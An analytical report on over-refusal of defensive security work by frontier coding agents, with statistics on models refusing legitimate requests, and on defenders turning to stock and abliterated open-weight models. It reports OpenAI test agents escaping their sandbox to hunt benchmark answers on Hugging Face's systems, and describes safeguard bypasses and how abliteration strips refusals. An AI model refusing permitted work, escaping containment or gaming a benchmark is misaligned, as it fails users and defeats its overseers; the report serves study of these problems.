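# When AI coding agents refuse security work: defenders' move to open-weight and uncensored models

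## Refusals, open-weight models and what counts as displacement

A coding agent is a language model running inside software that lets it read files, execute commands and work through a task in many steps. The best known, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are frontier coding agents, which normally run on their developers' own closed models. Customers send requests to the company's servers and never have a copy of the model. Security practitioners use these agents to review code, find vulnerabilities and check patches, but the developers restrict some of that work because attackers can use the same skills. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Some practitioners report finishing a job with an open-weight model after a frontier coding agent refused to help.

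People discussing these switches in public tend not to distinguish between kinds of refusal or kinds of model, and they often assume that the refusal caused the switch. Little can be concluded from the cases until those distinctions are made and the question of cause is considered separately.

### Why defence looks like attack

Suppose an agent reviews a program that opens image files and reports that one function copies data into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. The report may be wrong, because an earlier function may already reject oversized files and make the flaw unreachable. The obvious test is to make an oversized file, open it in a private copy of the program and see whether the program crashes. If it does, the maintainers know the bug is real, and they can open the same file in the patched version to confirm the fix. But an attacker would also start with a file that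 crashes the program, and a request to trigger the bug reads the same whether it comes from an attacker or a maintainer.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, treat this step as a separate class of task, which they call proof of trigger. They argue that refusal works poorly here when a model judges only the text of the prompt, because a request for authorized work on a deliberately vulnerable local program can sound just like a request for an attack.

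The developers do not really dispute this. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing and exploit development are high-risk dual use. Anthropic accepts that both are part of security professionals' daily work, and that only who is asking and under what authorization separates legitimate requests from harmful ones. It still blocks these requests until it can better limit access to people it knows. Even the prohibited category includes techniques that Anthropic says defenders use regularly, such as evading detection software. OpenAI draws a similar line for GPT-6 Astra. The broadly released version reviews and patches code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

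Asking users to explain a request does not reliably show whether it is legitimate, because anyone can claim authorization and a model usually cannot check the claim. CNA reported in July 2026 that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches had tricked models by presenting the work as legitimate defense.

Fable 5's history shows that disputes over what a model should refuse can be narrow. The US government placed export controls on the model on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers could bypass its safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and that the researchers' work was all routine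 and defensive. Anthropic has an interest in this account, though it names the models it compared. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it acknowledged that the classifier flags more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Three ways a closed service says no

The oldest form of refusal comes from the model itself, which its developer has trained to turn down certain requests. The user gets a reply saying the model will not help, or a partial answer that leaves out what the user asked for. For instance, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials, according to the company's *Cyber Safety*.

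A classifier block comes from a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that watches the exchange and stops the main model from responding when it detects a potentially harmful request or output. The main model might otherwise have answered. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers to distinguish these blocks from the model's own refusals, because software that calls the model directly receives the same "refusal" signal in both cases and has to check an accompanying category label to learn which classifier fired.

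Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists memory, search results and files among the things the classifiers check, so content that the user never typed can trigger one. This is a risk for an agent working through a repository full of suspicious code.

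Safeguards can block unexpected requests. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Graham Helton (2026) recounts asking Claude Code in April 2026 to help him identify interesting patterns in new configuration options for git hooks, the scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically at certain points. He got an error message saying that his request had triggered restrictions on cyber content and pointing him to a form for requesting an adjustment. Published categories don't reliably predict what will be blocked either. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classes malware reverse engineering as benign use, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the company's generally available models.

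Fallback routing is the least visible kind of denial because the user still gets an answer. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cyber request, the service reruns it on Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model that has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Claude Code and Anthropic's other applications do this by default. They notify the user of the switch, and the conversation then stays on Opus unless the user changes it back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who call the model through Anthropic's programming interface get only a refusal unless they configure the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

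Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all users, the great majority of whom never raise a security question. On its help page, Anthropic tells people doing cyber work to expect "high fallback rates" but gives no number. Anthropic says the newer Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may also fall back to Opus 4.8 for exploit generation, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities, but can still scan source code.

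OpenAI earlier routed high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, it instead runs an additional check that can delay a response and may end with a message that the content can't be shown. The user can choose to retry on a weaker model, but Codex does not switch silently. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, all its requests can go through the extra check for a while, whatever their subject. Full-time security researchers are likely to send that many.

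Companies combine these measures. OpenAI describes using trained refusals, system-level classifiers and later detection of abuse, and Anthropic describes much the same approach. So when a practitioner writes that "Claude refused", the model may have declined, a classifier may have blocked the request, or a weaker model may have given an inadequate answer, and only the first is evidence of what the model was trained to do.

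### Kinds of open-weight model

A model's weights are the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers.

A stock model is an open-weight model used as its developer released it, with its safety training intact, so it can also refuse tasks. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that most open and closed models go through some degree of safety alignment. But a stock model run on someone's own machine doesn't have the provider's classifier or routing. It might therefore accept a task that a closed service refused, even though no one has removed its safety training. It may have been trained to refuse different tasks, or the closed model might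 also have done the task if a classifier hadn't stopped it. Anthropic's products are an example of how safeguards can differ on the same model. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it gives to selected defenders, share an underlying model but have different safeguards.

Security-fine-tuned models are trained further on security material to make them better at security work. This training may also make them refuse less, but not necessarily.

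An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered to refuse less, either by further training or by editing the weights directly. If the weights were edited to reduce refusals, the model is called abliterated, a word that combines "ablation" and "obliteration". WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report from the US broadcaster NPR, counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, against about 600 in 2024. These counts of listings show that supply has grown, but they don't measure how many defenders use abliterated models.

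Press coverage often fails to distinguish stock models from altered ones. CBS News, for example, used Hugging Face's response to a July 2026 intrusion to illustrate the benefits of being able to modify a model, but the model Hugging Face named was a stock one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Stock and altered models carry different risks, and evidence about one kind does not apply to the other.

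### The idea behind abliteration

A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with very many dimensions, and a direction in that space sometimes corresponds to a recognizable property of the text or of the reply the model is about to give. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction controlled refusal in each chat model studied. The unmodified models refused nearly all of a standard set of 100 harmful instructions. Suppressing the direction made the models refuse less often and produce unsafe answers, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless instructions. Abliteration makes the suppression permanent by building it into the model's weights.

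*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared eleven categories of refusal and found that they correspond to distinct directions. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Steering a model with the different directions nevertheless had similar effects on whether it refused, which the paper explains by a shared core plus features particular to each category. Suppressing a direction still left some components of refusal in place, so an abliterated model may continue to refuse some requests.

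David and Gervais caution that weight editing and fine-tuning can unintentionally change more than a model's refusals, and that altered models often differ from the originals in other technical ways, such as how compressed they are. If an abliterated model does better or worse than the original on a security task, the missing refusals are only one possible explanation.

### The software around the model

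A model by itself only produces text. Software called a scaffold, or harness, turns it into an agent by supplying tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act. David and Gervais, for example, built a simple scaffold for their tests. It copies the task's files into a temporary workspace and sends the model its instructions. The model replies with a proposed action, and the scaffold runs it if the rules permit and returns the output. This cycle repeats until the model submits a final result or exhausts its budget. The network stays off unless a task needs a fixed local copy of some resource.

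Claude Code and Codex are scaffolds too, sold together with a model and the provider's safeguards. Someone who moves to an open-weight model has to supply a scaffold, and its quality affects what the model can achieve. In early runs by David and Gervais, several of the models with their safety training intact failed mostly because they mishandled the required format for actions, so the researchers added a more forgiving controller. When someone reports only that an open-weight model failed at a task, the scaffold may be the reason.

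### What a refused practitioner can do

Rephrasing is the easiest response to a refusal, and providers suggest it. OpenAI advises narrowing the request to the defensive outcome and leaving out unnecessary exploit detail, but adds that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed. This advice has limits for the image-file bug, because the outcome the defender wants is the crashing input itself. Resending the same request to Fable 5 is usually pointless because the flagged text is still in the conversation and, as Bricken and colleagues note, triggers the block again.

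The practitioner can also apply for vetted access, where a provider loosens its cyber restrictions for people it has checked. Approval takes time, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. The access may also not cover the task. OpenAI, for example, reserves exploit validation for a tier that individuals cannot apply to directly. Alternatively, the practitioner can do the refused step by hand with ordinary security tools.

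The last option is to switch to another model. A rival's closed model may accept the request, so the switch need not be to an open-weight one. It can also be partial. Someone might keep Claude Code for nearly everything and pass only the refused step to a model on their own machine. One displaced task is much weaker evidence of a shift in the profession than one displaced customer.

### Three tests of displacement

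In this report, displacement means a switch to another model that happened because of a refusal and would not have happened without it. This definition gives three tests for the open-weight cases.

1. **A refusal occurred.** An error message, a log or a specific account of the request counts for much more than a general complaint about guardrails. It helps to know which form the denial took.
2. **An open-weight model then did the task.** The account should name the model, say whether it was stock or altered, and show that it finished the work that the closed service had denied. Downloading a model, or recommending one to others, is not enough.
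3. **The person would otherwise have stayed.** But for the refusal, they would have completed the task on the closed service.

The third is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and people have other good reasons to run their own models. In security work, the strongest is probably confidentiality. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and comparable models to be retained for 30 days. It says it will not train on the data, but a firm holding a client's unreleased code or the evidence from a breach may have promised not to send it to anyone. Cost is another reason. CNA described GLM-5.2 as nearly rivalling the leading American models in coding and agentic work at a lower price.

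Open-weight models also give users more control, because a downloaded model stays as it is unless its owner adapts it. The provider of a closed model can suddenly cut off access. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it suspended Fable 5 for all users because it could not verify their nationality in real time. Anyone who moved to an open-weight model that month had a reason unrelated to refusals.

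These motives can also combine with a refusal. Anthropic's vetted programme requires data retention by default, so a practitioner blocked by a classifier might turn down this official remedy for confidentiality reasons and run a local model instead. This case can still pass the third test if the practitioner would have finished the task on the closed service had nothing blocked it. That is plausible if they were already using the service on the same material, but much less so if their contract had ruled it out from the start. The most useful evidence is therefore a record of what the person was using just before the refusal and what they went back to afterwards.

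## How often models refuse defenders: the cyber defence competition study

The first test of displacement is whether a refusal occurred, so it helps to know how often models refuse legitimate security work. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, tried to measure this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). They used 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which "blue teams" of students defend live computer systems against a "red team" of professionals. They treated every request as legitimate because it came from a sanctioned defensive exercise, so they counted every refusal as a mistake.

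The study tested three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet represented safety-focused models and GPT-4o represented general frontier models. The third was Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, unmodified. Each conversation was one request and one reply, so the study is about chat models rather than coding agents. The three models refused 291 times in total.

| Requests | Refusal rate |
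|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Answered by GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Answered by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| With an offensive term | 30.5% |
| Without an offensive term | 11.2% |
| Stating authorization | 21.8% |
| Not stating authorization | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
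| Log analysis | 0% |

The three models' refusal rates average 12.1%, which suggests that each model received about a third of the requests. Campbell and colleagues say the models faced identical defensive contexts, but they do not compare the models request by request. Some of the gap between Claude's and Llama's rates could therefore come from differences in what students asked each one.

### How the researchers recognized a refusal

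Software labelled the 2,390 replies by searching for typical refusal phrases, such as "I can't help", references to guidelines and warnings about misuse, and nobody read them all. A single match was enough to label a reply a refusal. The paper distinguishes flat denials, denials with an explanation or deflection, and "degraded assistance", meaning generic guidance without actionable detail, and counts all three in its 12.2% refusal rate. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post on Scale's own site, Campbell (2026) instead describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says the figure rises when degraded answers are included. The two accounts conflict, and the paper's is more detailed.

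Some of the phrases would also flag helpful replies as refusals. A reply might include "I'm unable to" because the chat model cannot log in to the student's server, and then list the commands to run. "Potentially malicious" can be a correct conclusion about a suspicious file. Such errors would inflate the rates most in hardening and malware analysis, the categories with the highest rates in the study. The paper does not report how often these errors occurred in each category.

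As a general check, three of the researchers labeled 200 replies by hand, and the software agreed with their majority verdict 80% of the time. The software classified 50% of the replies as refusals, while the researchers classified 35% as refusals. These figures imply that about 35 of the 100 replies the software flagged were false alarms, and that it missed about five refusals among the other 100.

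Campbell and colleagues take this to mean that their rates are upper bounds, which doesn't quite follow. They describe the sample as random, but a random sample should have contained about 12% flagged replies, not 50%, so theirs probably over-represents suspected refusals. In the full dataset, unflagged replies outnumber flagged ones by about seven to one, so missed refusals in 5% of them would roughly offset the false alarms. The overall rate could therefore still be near 12%, although some of the replies counted as refusals would be different. This estimate extrapolates from only five missed refusals, so the real rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

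### Offensive words and sensitive tasks

The paper's main finding is that models refused requests containing any of eleven offensive terms, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass", 2.72 times as often as other requests. The researchers sorted different requests into two groups by whether a listed term appeared, though they call the groups semantically equivalent in their abstract. A student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from a student who doesn't, so the models may have been reacting to the task rather than the word.

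The words also account for few of the refusals. The published rates imply that about 118 requests contained a listed term and that the models refused 36 of them. The other 255 refusals, 88% of the total, were for requests with none of these words, so avoiding the list would not have prevented most refusals.

Another analysis in the same paper supports this finding. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier using offensive terms and authorization statements scored 0.572, while one using embeddings, numerical representations of a request's whole meaning, scored 0.827. Refused requests also tended to resemble one another. On average, the models had refused 32.7%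 of the ten requests most similar to a refused request, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one.

Campbell and colleagues infer that models learn to refuse requests whose meaning is close to that of harmful content. This is plausible, and more so than a simple reaction to keywords. But the classifiers were predicting the software's labels, including the wrong ones. If students who paste in suspicious files tend to get replies containing "potentially malicious", the embeddings would capture that pattern too, even though it has nothing to do with models refusing requests close to harmful content.

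Refusal rates vary widely between tasks, and a task's closeness to attack doesn't easily explain why. A high rate for malware analysis makes sense, because it requires studying what an attacker's program does. But the highest rate, 43.8%, is for hardening, which means locking down a system's configuration and is about as defensive as security work gets. That figure could rest on very few requests, such as seven refusals out of sixteen, since the paper doesn't report the number of requests for each task.

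The software also sorted requests into task categories by keyword. It checked the categories in a fixed order and used the first match, so a request to harden a server after a breach went into incident response. The "system hardening" category therefore includes only the hardening requests that didn't match an earlier category.

### Does stating authorization backfire?

Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were on the blue team or taking part in a competition, and 11.6% of requests without such a statement. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned to associate claims of authorization with attackers, who often make false ones. It is also possible that people explain themselves when they know a request sounds bad, in which case models would have refused those requests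 more often even without the explanation.

The researchers tried to separate these possibilities by having a language model rewrite requests without the authorization statement but with the same technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Taken at face value, this drop accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between the two groups, and it is the closest the study comes to a causal result.

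This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. The paper describes rewriting refused requests, but a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some of those requests might have succeeded on a second try without any changes. The paper doesn't report resending them unaltered as a control. The rewriting can also change more than the authorization statement. In the one example the paper prints, a student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, as part of a competition try-out for training "cyber athletes". Llama refused, but it accepted a version that replaced the competition with a "cybersecurity challenge" and the training of athletes with improving "our skills". Both versions mention a contest of some kind, and neither really claims permission to test a particular network.

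The example also casts some doubt on the premise that every refusal in the dataset was a mistake, because although a coach might well want such a tool, an intruder might too.

The paper shows only a correlation between offensive vocabulary and refusals. Its appendix presents the rewriting as evidence that the vocabulary causes refusals, but the printed instruction tells the rewriting model to keep offensive terms and remove only the authorization. The 50.0% refusal rate for requests containing both an offensive term and an authorization statement is probably based on about ten requests, since five refusals out of ten is the split that fits the other published rates.

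Campbell and colleagues conclude that models should reason about a user's intent and treat authorization as something a system can check. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes relying less on stated intent and weighing a request's potential harm against its defensive benefit.

### What refusals do to a multi-step job

Refusals matter more when a job has several steps and each depends on the last. Suppose an agent responds to a break-in by investigating the incident, analyzing the malware it finds and then hardening the system. At the study's rates, it would avoid refusal 81.1% of the time at the first step, 65.7% at the second and 56.2% at the third. If refusals are independent, the chance of getting through all three steps without one is 0.811 × 0.657 × 0.562, or about 30%.

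Refusals at the three steps probably aren't independent, because all three steps concern the same break-in and the agent normally uses the same model throughout. If the refusals overlapped as much as possible, the agent would complete 56% of jobs. If no job were refused more than once, it would complete only 3%. If 35% of the flagged replies in each category were false alarms, as in the hand-labeled sample, the estimate that assumes independence would rise from 30% to about 49%. This ignores any refusals the software missed.

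Single-turn data can't narrow this down much. An agent might call the model dozens of times within one step, which gives it more chances to meet a refusal, but it also carries context from earlier steps that could make a request look more or less suspicious. Campbell and colleagues argue that agents are worse off than people because they cannot rephrase a refused request, and that an agent might fail silently and report the job complete while the system remains exposed, but they did not test any agents. A developer can program a scaffold to retry, alert a person or pass the step to another model, and some providers' fallback routing already does the last. The 30% figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly moderate refusal rates compound.

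### Refusal rates in 2026 models

The study came out in March 2026 but tested models that were already old, so its refusal rates should not be applied to current coding agents. Newer measurements exist, but none repeats the study with the same requests.

The closest comparison is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. Anthropic gave each model the standard Claude Code tools and ran 61 dual-use or benign security requests ten times each. Its policies allow all of these requests, which included running network reconnaissance tools and analyzing the output of a penetration test. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both succeeded 99.82% of the time, and Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 99.64% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 91.55% of the time, failing to help about once in every twelve attempts. Anthropic had noted in Sonnet 5's system card that the model refused malicious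 requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more requests it should have helped with.

Anthropic's evaluation, unlike the competition data, also included 61 malicious requests. These matter because a model that refuses nothing would also have a low refusal rate on legitimate work. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.00%, a difference of about three percentage points, but Sonnet 5's refusal rate on legitimate work was about eight points higher. Mythos 5 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5, at 90.25%, with almost no loss on legitimate ones.

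These figures don't establish that over-refusal has nearly disappeared from Anthropic's best models, because the company ran the test without the additional safeguards that may be present in deployment. The test therefore measures what the models were trained to refuse, but not what classifiers block. Its 61 requests are also limited to those Anthropic permits, so they don't include a practitioner asking for a working exploit to confirm a bug.

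To compare the classifiers, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5's, and Anthropic expects users to find that Opus 5 blocks defensive work about as often as earlier Opus models. The result supports complaints that Fable 5 interrupted defensive work, although a model selected the sessions and Anthropic, which built both systems, made the comparison.

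FrontierBench is a general benchmark of 74 difficult tasks with an emphasis on science and engineering, including computational biology and physics simulation. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of calls to the model, spread over 26% of trials. For Opus 5 the figures were 5% and 4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no classifiers. Anthropic doesn't separate flags for biology from flags for security, so these figures are not refusal rates for defenders. They do show that the rate on demanding technical work can far exceed Fable 5's launch average of under 5% of sessions. Anthropic has kept such restrictions in newer models, and its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards that prevent certain cybersecurity tasks.

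OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that they can create friction for benign users, but doesn't say how much. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, relays OpenAI's August figures for advanced requests, which involve exploit chains, authentication bypass and privilege escalation. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, or 2.0% with the system-level safeguards removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized version, completed 95.0%.

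Almost all of the ordinary model's failures on these requests therefore come from the model rather than from a separate classifier. OpenAI restricts this kind of work on purpose, so the 1.5% is not an error rate. But penetration testers would get little reassurance from a general benchmark score near 100% on permitted requests.

### Refusals that miss their target

Agents can also refuse the wrong things. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and asked them to test websites for vulnerabilities. Some targets were bare dummy servers that the researchers built and presented under the addresses of real websites. An agent that inspected one of these pages could have seen that it was a demonstration.

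GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every one of these harmless tasks. The refusal rate was 99% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, 85% for Claude Opus 4.5, 70% for Gemini 3 Flash and 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several models cited the address to justify refusing.

In the next test, the agents saw realistic sites, made by inserting vulnerable pages into copies of real government, healthcare, power and transport websites. Jones and colleagues think agents should always refuse offensive work on such targets. Six of the eight models refused 5% of the time or less, including both Claude models, which never refused. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from refusing every dummy target to refusing none of the realistic ones. The change of target doesn't explain the whole reversal between the two tests, because the assignments were also worded differently.

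A single refusal rate is hard to interpret because the same model can look extremely strict or extremely permissive depending on how a task is presented. A model that often refuses harmless work doesn't necessarily refuse dangerous work often. If one practitioner reports constant refusals and another reports none, they could both be right, even about the same model.

### Open-weight models refuse too

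The competition study offers some support for using open-weight models, since Llama had the lowest refusal rate of the three, but the stock Llama model still refused 6.6% of requests. If the three models had received comparable requests, switching to Llama would have avoided about two-thirds of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals but only about a third of GPT-4o's. The study included no abliterated or otherwise uncensored model.

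A model that rarely refuses can still be of little use. Jones and colleagues included one open-weight model, Nemotron Super 120B, which refused only 3% of the dummy tasks. They scored each model's utility by multiplying its success rate on dummy targets by the share of tasks it did not refuse. Nemotron scored 2%, largely because it struggled to work as an agent, often sending malformed commands or stopping early. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, scored 74%, so someone choosing on these results alone would have moved to another closed model.

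The competition data don't show what the students did after a refusal, because each conversation ends with the model's reply. Campbell writes that defenders "quietly work around the tools", but offers no data on how many do or what they use instead. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have given some idea of how much refusals hurt teams' performance, but the paper reports no result.

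## Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to use closed frontier models to investigate a break-in, ran into refusals, and finished the analysis on GLM-5.2, an unmodified open-weight model. This is the best-documented case so far of a defender switching models after a refusal, although almost everything known about it comes from the company itself.

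### The intrusion

The intruder got in through the system that processes datasets uploaded by users. A malicious dataset let it run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, and from there it collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, with reduced cyber refusals and no production classifiers. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and went looking for them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack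 on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

### What the hosted models blocked

Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the compromise. The team then wanted AI agents to work out what had happened from the full log of the intruder's actions. This meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads and traces of the channel the intruder used to control its programs. Rewording the requests could not avoid this, because an investigator who wants to know what a scrambled block of code did has to submit the code.

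The team first used "frontier models behind commercial APIs", meaning closed models that it accessed over the internet. According to Hugging Face, the providers' guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

Hugging Face named no provider in that first disclosure. It published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Fortune (2026) reports that this account identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes the company's statement that they "refused a large part of that work". *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services firm noze, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, name the same two models. These accounts all draw on Hugging Face's version of events, so their agreement isn't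 independent confirmation.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, added a detail in the *Financial Times* in September. The tool that failed was a commercial security-analysis product built on Claude Code, according to 鲍's Chinese summary of the article, *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*. If so, the case involved a frontier coding agent and is more relevant to this report than the July disclosure suggested. This account is compatible with the disclosure, because software built on Claude Code also sends its requests to Anthropic's models over the internet.

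Some press accounts overstate this evidence. CNA wrote that leading US models had declined the task, but both models named since are Anthropic's. Hugging Face did refer to "providers", so it may have tried other companies' models. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's or Google's models refused to work on this log.

It is also unclear whether a classifier blocked the requests or the model itself declined them. "Blocked by the providers' safety guardrails" suggests a classifier, while "refused" could describe the model's own reply. Fable's fallback routing to Opus might explain why both names appear, but this is a guess.

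### The analysis on GLM-5.2

The team moved the work to GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. Agents running on the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events and helped the team reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The team also extracted indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that help defenders recognize the same intruder elsewhere. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

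Much of the evidence was unreadable at first because the intruder had compressed and scrambled its messages. According to noze, the responders used GLM-5.2 to undo the scrambling and decode the payloads. Once the team had reproduced the intruder's key, it could recover four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs had found. A cyber classifier might well block requests like these, which involve working out how an attacker's code hides itself.

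Rob T. Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, says the log was full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The team couldn't tell this code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's responders reviewed, so he had access to the people involved but was not an outside examiner. When noze wrote its summary, no independent forensic investigation had confirmed Hugging Face's findings.

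As far as the disclosures show, nobody had removed GLM-5.2's safety training. The team used a version that Nvidia had quantized, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Quantization can change a model's behaviour slightly, but it isn't meant to suppress refusals. According to 鲍's summary, Wolf's article describes Nvidia's version as an extension of GLM-5.2 that let the team set its own guardrails. That could just mean that no outside provider was filtering the requests. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, calls GLM-5.2 "unconstrained", which is misleading for a stock model. Hugging Face hasn't said whether GLM-5.2 refused any of the work.

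### What it takes to run the model

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and a permissive MIT licence, according to the news site Forkast. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters to produce each piece of text. This saves computation but not much memory, because all the parameters normally have to be loaded.

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone would take up about 1.5 terabytes. Nvidia's 4-bit version reduces them to roughly 370 gigabytes, plus some overhead and the working memory needed to process long logs. An H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed model needs at least five just to load, and a server with eight would be more practical.

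Smaller machines may be enough for a user who can wait for answers. One reader commented under Hugging Face's disclosure that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers with enough room for forensic work. Four Sparks, with 128 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the compressed weights. The reader gave no speeds, and a setup that is fast enough for one analyst's questions could be far too slow for a group of agents working through 17,000 events.

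Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it already had the hardware and the staff. Most security teams have neither. Talos warns that buying the chips can take months and that running a model in-house takes specialized staff. A team can instead rent capacity from services such as Together AI or Amazon Bedrock, which Talos says will run a customer's chosen model without adding refusals. But dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity can bring back the provider's filters and concerns about where the data goes.

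### Does the case count as displacement?

The evidence that a refusal occurred is good but incomplete. Hugging Face specified what it submitted and why the guardrails blocked it, but it has not published an error message or a count of blocked requests. The phrase "a large part" also implies that the Claude models did some of the work.

The evidence that an open-weight model then did the task is stronger. Hugging Face named the model and listed what the analysis produced. OpenAI had no obvious reason to advertise a competitor's model, yet it wrote that Hugging Face had begun containment and forensic reconstruction with open-source models before the two companies' teams connected.

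The order of events suggests that Hugging Face might have stayed with the closed service if it hadn't refused the work. The team tried the hosted models first, with the same kind of material, so neither cost nor confidentiality had ruled them out. Hugging Face presented confidentiality as a second benefit of the switch, but it doesn't seem to have been the cause. The company said that no attacker data, and none of the credentials the data referred to, left its environment. That can only be true of the analysis on GLM-5.2, since the team had already sent attack material to the hosted models, or tried to.

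The company's commercial interest is the main reason to treat its account with caution. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that chief executive Clement Delangue has built the business around open models and has opposed US policies that would restrict them. A story in which closed models fail and an open one succeeds serves his interests. But the company also admitted that it had turned to closed models first and wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", two details it would probably have left out if it were inventing a sales pitch.

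On balance, the investigation is a real case of a defender switching away from closed models for one task. It doesn't show that Hugging Face gave up closed models for security work, and OpenAI has since admitted the company to its vetted access programme.

### Did the refusals delay the response?

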